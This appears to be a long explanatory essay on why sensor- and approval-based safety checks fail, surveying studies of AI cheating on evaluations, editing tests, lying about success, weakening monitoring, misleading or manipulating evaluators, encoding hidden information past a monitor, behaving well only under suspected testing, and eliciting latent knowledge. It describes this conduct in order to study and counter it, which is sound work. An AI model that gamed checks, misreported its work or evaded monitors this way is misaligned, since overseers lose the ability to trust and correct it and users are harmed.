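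The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating, and people checked the successful cases. Hamin and Edelman, who presented the results in late 2025, distinguish finding a leaked solution from exploiting a flaw in the grader. Only the second resembles fooling a sensor. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, models successfully exploited the grader in at least 0.2% of logs. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a failing check but disabled the check instead.

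The highest rate was 4.8%, on a cybersecurity benchmark where models had to use a particular software flaw to produce some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Several models instead produced the effect by overwhelming the server. The grader correctly registered that the server was down, but not whether the flaw had been used to bring it down. Christiano and colleagues' question about what caused a normal-looking result applies here too.

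Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. The center, CAISI, found that five models had edited the tests used to grade them on SWE-bench Verified. These edits never worked because the scoring system restores the original test files before grading. Restoring the originals is a good way to protect a stored record, but it did nothing about the disabled check, which was in the code the model was supposed to change.

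CAISI counts these cases as cheating whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* explains that a test loses its value whenever a model passes in a way the tester didn't intend. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass. Any pass had to be a cheat, which made cheating much easier to recognize. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

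Without that device, testers need another way to recognize a cheat. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents programming problems and easy ways to hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work detected clear cases very well, and adding tests that the agents couldn't see improved detection little. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly.

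### How often do current models cheat?

The newest models from some developers cheat far less on some tests. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, began publishing results from tests it funds itself. Its reward hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

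Results are less encouraging on another benchmark, CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time. That was the lowest rate, and the next-lowest was 39%. A model's cheating rate depends on how tempting and how difficult the tasks are, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

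Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two in which they generally did, though one developer's models were an exception in each, and a third in which they cheated less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend in cybersecurity tests, although every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

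AI agents also cheat in ordinary work. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026), by the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that lied about succeeding or that weakened monitoring or review. According to Rogero, both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

A cheating rate of 0.8% would do little damage to a task score, but it would be alarming for a catastrophe criterion, where even a single false pass can be unacceptable. If an agent cheated independently at 0.8% of its opportunities, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 opportunities would be 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day.

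### From task scores to safety

People disagree about whether a model that cheats on a programming test would also conceal a catastrophe. METR acknowledges that models may treat its tasks as games in which unusual solutions are welcome. The cheating it saw was also easy to spot, since the models usually described what they were doing and their programs often failed in obvious ways. But o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said that researchers would use its work to fight Alzheimer's disease. METR thought the model could probably tell the scenario was contrived, so the result is only weak evidence about real emergencies.

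*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, provides better evidence that the habit can spread. It examined what else changes when a model learns to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products. According to Rogero's summary, the model also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, though researchers don't fully understand why. The model learned to cheat on tests that produced only task scores, but sabotage of monitoring could directly affect a catastrophe criterion.

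Cheating for a task score has already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and of several other victims. Rogero writes that they were apparently trying to cheat on tests. The score covered only the test answers, so it did not reflect the damage to other people's systems. In a milder case at AISI, a setup mistake had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. It set off a security alert but did no damage.

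AI agents have come closest to defeating a catastrophe criterion when they weakened the monitoring of their own work, as some did in the coding sessions that Transluce examined. Weaker monitoring could let a dangerous action pass without a warning, whatever the agent's motive.

AISI found that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. So an overseer who can no longer trust a sensor can't rely on the model's own account instead.

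## How can overseers approve while the catastrophe happens?

Under an approval-based criterion, an overseer also has to look at the record of what happened to the diamond and decide whether to approve. An AI can get approval it doesn't deserve by hiding facts from the overseer, presenting misleading evidence or arguments, or changing the overseer.

Suppose the vault's AI has let a thief take the diamond. It could leave the alarm out of its nightly report. It could report the alarm but convincingly blame it on a moth. Or it could have spent the past year persuading the owner that possessions are a burden, so that she approves even when shown the whole theft. Let *J* be the rule by which an overseer turns the record *o(w)* into a verdict. Hiding the alarm changes *o(w)*, misleading the overseer means finding a record for which *J* gives the wrong verdict, and changing the overseer replaces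 *J* itself.

### Sincere approval

The owner who has come to see her diamond as a burden approves sincerely, and the record she approved may be accurate. Signed footage and extra cameras would only confirm what she already knows. Somebody could distinguish her from a deceived owner by explaining exactly what happened, because only a deceived owner would then withdraw her approval.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets him hooked on addictive games, his preferences may become easier to predict and satisfy, so his ratings go up. The paper defines the assistant's true goal by the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. This definition correctly counts getting him hooked as a failure, but "idealized" needs to be defined carefully, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

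An AI can also influence approval without changing anyone's opinion. It might give reviewers a reason to say yes, such as a bonus for launching on time, or it might influence who does the reviewing. Suppose four of a company's ten reviewers would approve a dangerous plan. A random panel of three would approve it by majority vote a third of the time. If the AI chooses the panel, it can pick three of those four and get a unanimous yes, even though every reviewer votes honestly.

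### A robot hand and an empty log

In a well-known case of undeserved approval from 2017, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the case. The training method came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. People watch pairs of short clips and choose the behavior they prefer, and the program learns to do what they choose. The robot didn't need any concept of an evaluator to learn the trick, because people preferred clips that looked like grasping and training strengthened whatever produced them. The researchers solved that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

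In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what this kind of feedback rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what happens. Let *s* be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and let *G(s)* be how good it is by the evaluator's own standards. She sees only a record of *s*, so she forms a belief about what probably happened and averages *G* over the possibilities to get *G*ₒᵦₛ*(s)*. When she compares two attempts, she usually prefers the one with the higher *G*ₒᵦₛ, and she does so more reliably when the gap is bigger.

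With enough comparisons, standard training learns *G*ₒᵦₛ, up to a constant, instead of *G*. The agent then maximizes *J*ₒᵦₛ, its average score as the evaluator sees it, rather than its true average score *J*. On any attempt, the evaluator's overestimation error is the amount by which *G*ₒᵦₛ exceeds *G*, and her underestimation error is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*ₒᵦₛ. Either error is zero if there is no such excess.

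Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its *J*ₒᵦₛ are both higher than a reference agent's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its *J* are both lower than the reference agent's, meaning that it does worse work to make a better impression.

An invented example shows how deceptive inflation arises. Success scores 1 and failure scores −1. One agent succeeds 60% of the time and leaves its error messages in the log. Another succeeds 50% of the time and deletes its error messages. The evaluator reads a clean log as success, so it gives the second agent an average score of 1 and the first an average of 0.2, even though the second fails more often.

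| | Succeeds 60%, shows errors | Succeeds 50%, hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| True average score | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Average score as the evaluator sees it | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Average overestimation error | 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

Training on her feedback will favor the agent that hides its errors, although it does worse work.

Distrusting all clean logs doesn't help her. Suppose she decides that a clean log means success only 75% of the time, which makes it worth 0.5. The agent that hides errors now averages 0.5, but the honest agent falls to −0.1, because she discounts its clean logs too. She could score both agents correctly if she knew which one produced each log, because a clean log is always worth 1 from the honest agent and 0 on average from the other. Lang and colleagues make the general point that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would have no gap between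 *J*ₒᵦₛ and *J*, but they consider this unrealistic.

Suspicion is more useful when success leaves a visible trace. Suppose a successful attempt prints a message and no attempt scores 0. An empty log then means either a hidden failure or no attempt. If the evaluator believes with probability *p* that an empty log conceals a failure, she values it at −*p*, and the agent that hides errors averages 0.5 − 0.5*p*. This falls below the honest agent's 0.2 once *p* exceeds 60%. Lang and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which an agent installs graphics software and can suppress the error messages. The agent switched from hiding errors to leaving them visible at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

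They also prove that whenever this kind of training goes wrong, at least one of the two failures occurs, provided that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. For any agent, *J*ₒᵦₛ − *J* equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. Suppose the agent that looks best to the evaluator isn't really the best, and the agent that really is best doesn't look best. Then the first agent has a higher *J*ₒᵦₛ and a lower *J* than the second, so its difference is larger. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error must be lower, which is overjustification.

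Making overseers more suspicious is likely to cause overjustification, though overjustification doesn't lead them to approve a catastrophe. In another simulation, a successful installation left the log empty. When the evaluator suspected that an empty log meant the agent had skipped the installation, the agent learned to print a long log that she didn't want to read.

If designers knew exactly what the evaluator would believe on seeing each record, they could account for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had failed, and it produced the best behavior in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had been suppressing errors, so feedback could not reveal how much the evaluator would mind. Their model also holds the evaluator's values and way of forming beliefs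 fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes them.

### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to predict human ratings, then trains a language model to produce outputs that the first model predicts people will rate highly. The researchers compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks.

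In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers knew the right answers from untimed human work on the reading questions and from much larger sets of tests for the programs.

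| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed.

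In the programming experiment, the researchers had noticed that people check programs with two or three easy tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available, and it learned to pass easy tests. When they rewarded correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often and gave more correct answers, so the problem probably came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

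These evaluators had little time, and the language models were small even then, with about 7 billion parameters. Still, Wen and colleagues used a common training method and didn't ask the models to deceive anyone. If a wrong answer stands for a catastrophe, the table shows the rate of false passes rising by 18 to 24 percentage points while approval suggests that the model is improving.

### Choosing whom to mislead

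Wen and colleagues' models had no information about the person who would judge them, but a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings has much more, because its judge is the person it is talking to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

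In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it at first and give better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Their later approval was sincere, so this is a small example of an AI changing its overseers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

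The most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations. The researchers made only 2% of users gullible or overdependent, and willing to reward a chatbot that encouraged their harmful desires. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage those desires, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Someone who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the change.

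Attempts to fix the problem helped only partly. The team used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies in the booking task, but the chatbot began to talk users out of traveling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training raised the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behavior.

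These experiments show that a small group of exploitable overseers can be enough to teach a model to exploit them. An approval-based criterion that averages over many overseers could miss this exploitation. No real users took part, so the experiments don't measure how often people reward manipulation.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with an AI overseer. A Gemini model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them based on the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. A second model read everything the first one wrote and penalized any mention of nationality.

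After ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model almost never got a penalty, yet its decisions were better than it could have made without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with more doubt. The monitor could read every word but didn't recognize that the tone conveyed nationality. Pressure from the monitor probably wasn't the cause, because the model still used tone in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

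### Models that suspect a test

Developers also rely on tests when they decide whether to approve a whole system. A model that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test can win approval, because the test record is accurate but omits how the model behaves the rest of the time. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests in the same way, except that engineers had programmed the software to recognize a test.

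Some invented numbers show how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as possible tests. If it recognizes nine out of ten tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. The model doesn't have to be certain that it is being tested to behave well. If misbehavior gains it 1 point outside a test and loses it 20 points during one, a model that maximizes its expected score will behave well whenever it estimates the chance of a test at above about 5%. Such a model could behave well for years and then misbehave once it has strong enough evidence that the situation is real.

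Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 showed that a model's beliefs about a grader's preferences can change what it does. The experiments didn't vary whether the model expected a grader, but a model that follows a grader's preferences has a reason to look for signs that a grader is present.

Suspicion could also make a model behave worse in tests than in real use. If o3 thought METR's Alzheimer's scenario was a game, it might have behaved better with real patients at stake. So when a model suspects a test, both good and bad results are weaker evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

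### The paperclip advertisement

The vault has some protection against an AI that changes its overseers, because people judge the forecast video before the AI acts. A plan can't change the people judging it unless the video itself persuades them. But Christiano and colleagues also consider plans too complicated for anyone to judge today. For these, they would have the AI predict how happy future people will be with the results, which gives it a reason to make those people easy to please.

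In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement to show a man. Five years after watching it, the man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can look back over his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. Even an AI that honestly answered every question he could understand might not help, because the advertisement works in a way that he can't distinguish from chance.

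Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the man with the people he might have become. Before he watched the advertisement, he could have watched any of many others and wouldn't have cared which. Almost all of those future selves think that filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea. If the AI gives weight to what all the selves conclude on average, the one who loves paperclips has little influence, and nobody has to work out whether or how the advertisement changed his mind.

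But an unusual conclusion isn't always the result of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most mixtures of gases unlike our air would slowly drive people mad. Averaging the conclusions people would reach in all possible atmospheres would then favor those of mad people. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like the ones humans have always lived in. They wouldn't simply trust whatever happens by default, since the default may include somebody else's manipulation.

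The other proposal is to have people in one possible future judge a different one, using the AI's honest predictions of what happens there. Making the people in a future easy to please would then not raise that future's score.

This would remove the most direct reason for manipulation, but it requires honest answers about futures that never happen. When other agents are involved, the AI must also work out what they might have done instead, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could get that information from the AI. The judges' preferences may also differ from those of the people whose lives they are judging. And if every plan the AI considers includes the same advertisement, the judges will have seen it too.

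### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

*Decoupled approval* applies a similar separation to training. Ordinarily, an agent takes an action and then receives feedback on it, so an action that corrupts the feedback can earn a high score. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent independently chooses two actions at each step. It carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and learns only from the overseer's answer.

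Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 1, tampering deserves 0, and tampering adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and honesty gets 1. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and tampers half the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it is tampering at the time, which adds 5 points to the score on average. The honest action therefore averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to be honest.

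Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues designed for studying tampering. REALab stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. The agent's task was to collect apples, including a valuable one behind a locked door.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
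| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback that tampering couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that agents disturb the blocks at a rate of about 6% even when they have nothing to gain. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from scoring each action by the overseer's approval and ignoring later rewards, before decoupling was added. An agent trained this way tampered when it happened to come across the blocks but didn't go looking for them.

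The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and the detector often missed this.

The mathematical guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering shifts every verdict by the same amount. An agent that puts its overseer in a good mood roughly meets this assumption, since a cheerful overseer scores everything higher. The paperclip advertisement doesn't, because it raises approval for paperclips in particular. In the example above, suppose that tampering adds 10 points only to questions about tampering. An agent that tampers half the time then gets an average of 5 points for those questions and 1 for honesty, so it learns to tamper more. If it tampers less than 10% of the time, honesty still scores higher. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee may hold if such tampering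 is rare enough.

The guarantee also assumes that the overseer's approval is accurate before anyone tampers with it. In the experiment, the approval came from a program that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human would have to judge actions without seeing their results, and the agents needed about 100 million steps of training. Decoupling protects accurate approval from some kinds of corruption, but it doesn't correct an overseer who misunderstands the action.

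### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues' method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), is meant to stop an agent from setting up a fake over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it. If an agent points the camera at a wall on Monday and gets a high score on Tuesday because nobody sees the theft, it becomes more likely to move the camera again. MONA credits Monday's action only with Monday's reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent therefore gains nothing by pointing the camera at a wall unless the overseer sees a good reason to do so, even if the overseer would never have detected the theft.

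One of the MONA experiments resembles the vault. In a small grid world, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

In a programming experiment, a model wrote tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. In the loan task, the model trained with MONA made decisions that were about as good as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected them.

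MONA limits performance because an agent can't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a blunder. When they published the method in January 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time, partly because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. The attacks on Hugging Face and others in July 2026 make that advice harder to rely on, even though the damage fell short of a catastrophe.

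The method also doesn't prevent fakes that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write the expected answers directly into its program. An agent still has a reason to make its overseer believe that its current action will turn out well. MONA therefore discourages a year-long campaign to change the owner's values, unless each step wins approval on its own, but it doesn't discourage sending one misleading message. Designers have to keep each step too small to cause a catastrophe, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small that would be for a highly capable system. MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model won't carry out longer schemes for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

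The protection also depends on not basing approval on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers scored each rewritten application by how well a fixed copy of the model made the decision from it. The model went back to conveying nationality through tone, because this helped the copy too.

To counter flattery, Liang and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach. They show overseers a simulation of what an AI's advice leads to before asking for a rating, so that pleasant but harmful advice loses its appeal. Farquhar and colleagues object that rewarding results gives an agent a reason to arrange how the results look. An overseer who waits for the results may then see only what the agent has arranged, though one who judges by foresight can still approve a plan that she misunderstands.

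## What does "eliciting latent knowledge" say is missing?

An overseer who misunderstands a plan may lack information that the AI has already used. The vault's planner picks a plan because its predictor forecasts good footage. If the footage will look good only because the plan freezes the camera's picture, the predictor must have taken the freeze into account. Christiano and colleagues use the term latent knowledge for information like this, which the model represents but the overseers can't observe. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report it honestly. Their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the standard account of what criteria based on sensors or approval leave out.

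### Adding a reporter

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first working out what will happen in the building and then turning this into video, although a real network may not divide so neatly. They add a component, the reporter, that branches off between these two stages. The reporter takes a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and answers it using the predictor's internal state.

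If the reporter is honest, the overseers can ask it whether the forecast video shows what will really be in the room, and reject the plan if the answer is no. The planner can search as widely as before, but fooling the camera no longer gets a plan approved.

Christiano and colleagues also require that the system with a reporter be about as fast and accurate as the original, and that training it take a similar amount of computation. If the honest version took far more computation to train or run, somebody would have a strong incentive to build the original instead.

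### When does a predictor know about a fake?

Suppose a plan freezes the camera's picture at nine o'clock and switches off half the lights at ten. A working camera would show the room getting darker, but the frozen picture stays bright. A predictor that didn't account for the freeze would wrongly forecast a darker picture. If a predictor reliably gets such cases right, its calculations must differ in some way between plans that freeze the picture and plans that don't. This difference needn't be a sentence, or even a single number.

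The argument is less convincing for a theft after the freeze. After nine o'clock nothing in the room affects the video, so a predictor could forecast it perfectly without working out whether anyone takes the diamond. But overseers who learned of the freeze would already have good reason to reject the plan.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They list features that together strongly suggest a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better. Applied to a reporter that describes a frozen camera as live, the list looks like this:

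- The question is plainly about something in the world, and its meaning is clear.
- The two answers are very different, unlike estimates of 52% and 55%.
- A frozen camera has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The AI understands how people talk about frozen cameras, even in hypothetical cases, and answers correctly when people can tell what happened.
- The freeze matters to the predictor's task, because the best forecast would be very different without it.
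- Some feature of the AI's calculations reliably tracks whether the camera is frozen, and the AI predicts better because of it.
- In this particular case, that feature makes the forecast fit a world with a frozen camera much better than a world with a live one.

None of these is a necessary condition, and people have to judge in each case whether they hold. Christiano and colleagues accept this for now because every method they have considered fails in some case where the model clearly knew the right answer. This kind of list can show that a reporter has failed, but it can't certify that a reporter is honest, which a developer would need before relying on one.

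### Two Bayes nets, two reporters

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does, including any clumsy attempt at tampering. They answer questions about what happened, and the reporter is trained to give the same answers. The hope is that the reporter will then answer honestly about plans people can't follow.

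To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference means using these probabilities to work out how likely the unknown values are when some of the others are known.

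A very small human net might have an arrow from "Did the plan tamper with the camera?" to "Does the video look normal?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer can't follow the plan but thinks 1% of such plans involve tampering. She believes that the video would look normal in 2% of cases with tampering and 99% of cases without it. When she sees a normal video, the probability she assigns to tampering is

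(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 4,900.

The predictor's net for the same vault may have a huge number of variables, including the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor sets the variables for the earlier footage and the plan to their known values, infers the rest, and reads its forecast from the variable for the later footage. Suppose the voltages make it 99% likely that the camera is frozen.

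A reporter could connect the two nets in two ways. The *direct translator* computes each variable in the human net from variables in the predictor's net. For example, the human net may record the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor's net records what is at each point in space. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and matches it to one of the human categories. When asked about the camera, it reports a 99% chance of tampering.

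The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the video from the predictor. It then does inference in the human net, as a person who had seen them would, and gives a 0.02% chance of tampering. This is what the overseer would believe from watching the video, while the direct translator's answer is what she should believe given what the predictor has inferred.

A human simulator can give wrong answers without trying to please anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that such a reporter reasons about the evidence for itself, much as a person would, instead of looking up the answer in the predictor. It gets hard questions wrong because it isn't capable of answering them, so a search for deceptive motives might find nothing wrong. But the essay adds that the more human mistakes the training data contains, the more likely a reporter is to learn to predict what people think.

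### A thousand labels

Suppose people label 1,000 easy cases, and developers later use the reporter on 100 cases of tampering that nobody could detect from the plan and the video. With invented numbers, and assuming that the predictor itself is never wrong, the two reporters compare as follows:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training errors if all 1,000 labels are correct | 0 | 0 |
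| Training errors if five labels are wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Tampering reported in the 100 later cases | 100 | 0 |

If all the labels are correct, both reporters have perfect scores, and the result depends on which one training favors. Now suppose five labels are wrong because a good glass copy fooled the labelers. The simulator makes the same five mistakes and keeps its perfect score, while training penalizes the translator for being right. More data of the same quality makes this worse. With 10,000 labels, the translator would have 50 apparent errors and the simulator would still have none.

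Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, last edited in 2016, describes an earlier version of this problem. An AI has to learn to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person puts various objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The developers want the AI to learn about strawberries, but the best predictor of the labels is whatever causes the button to be pressed. If the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, the peel explains the label, and no fact about strawberries does.

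The AI could test the two ideas by pressing the button itself when there is no strawberry. The result would favor the button, for the same reason Cohen's sheet of paper favored the number the camera saw. Yudkowsky thought the machine learning of the time might offer a start on the problem. But a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand the person at the button so well that the best predictor of the labels would always include her.

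Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially the same counterexample as theirs, but they mostly set wrong labels aside. Training could produce a human simulator even from perfect data, so removing errors wouldn't be enough. And a method that favored the direct translator when the data was perfect would probably tolerate a few mistakes.

A recent theorem supports the concern about perfect data. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl (2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training could still produce honest agents most of the time. Friedl also shows that under some conditions, correct feedback gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly during training.

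Evidence from real models is less direct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that there is already a gap between what models know and what they report. It cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that language models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct. This is evidence that models have knowledge their answers don't express, but not that training turns them into human simulators.

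In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform deliberately when the overseer appears not to know the answer, and to cooperate otherwise. The strongest of these models retains its knowledge but resists attempts to extract the answer. They created this behavior to test remedies, so their results don't show how often it would arise by accident.

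### What an observer would conclude and what is so

The predictor forecasts the later footage from the earlier footage and the plan. The overseers see the same earlier footage and plan, plus the forecast, so they have at least as much evidence. A fake and a real success may have identical footage, but they come from different plans, so a record that includes the plan distinguishes them in principle. However, the overseers lack the predictor's understanding of what the plan does. If they can't follow either plan, they give both the same verdict.

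A human simulator doesn't help with this. It applies the same human reasoning to the same plan and video, so the overseers learn nothing they couldn't have concluded themselves. It may even do harm, because someone who sees normal footage and then gets the answer "no tampering" may mistake that answer for a second, independent check.

The vault's owner cares whether the diamond is really safe, whatever an observer would conclude. A direct translator would help a sensor-based or approval-based criterion better reflect this by adding what the predictor has worked out about the world. The translator would be only as accurate as the predictor, so the criterion could still wrongly judge the diamond safe after a theft that the predictor failed to foresee.

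### When the AI's concepts don't match ours

A direct translator needs something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. This is hard to write when the two sets of concepts differ, which is called an ontology mismatch. People might think about solid objects and fluids while the AI represents only atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI represents vibrating strings. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the report, observes that predictors can also differ from each other. A simple one might treat the diamond as a basic object that stays the same over time, while a more detailed one might treat it as a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light the same way from one frame to the next.

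The AI's concepts could also be more abstract than ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about messier mismatches, in which the AI's concepts can't be described as either more detailed or less detailed versions of ours. In 2021 they could recognize some structures inside large language models but not many others. Similarly, Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he could measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem but couldn't predict the rate by analyzing how the model works.

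Christiano and colleagues give one fully specified example, based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor understands these rules and reasons about individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They use changes in these numbers to infer the existence of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally.

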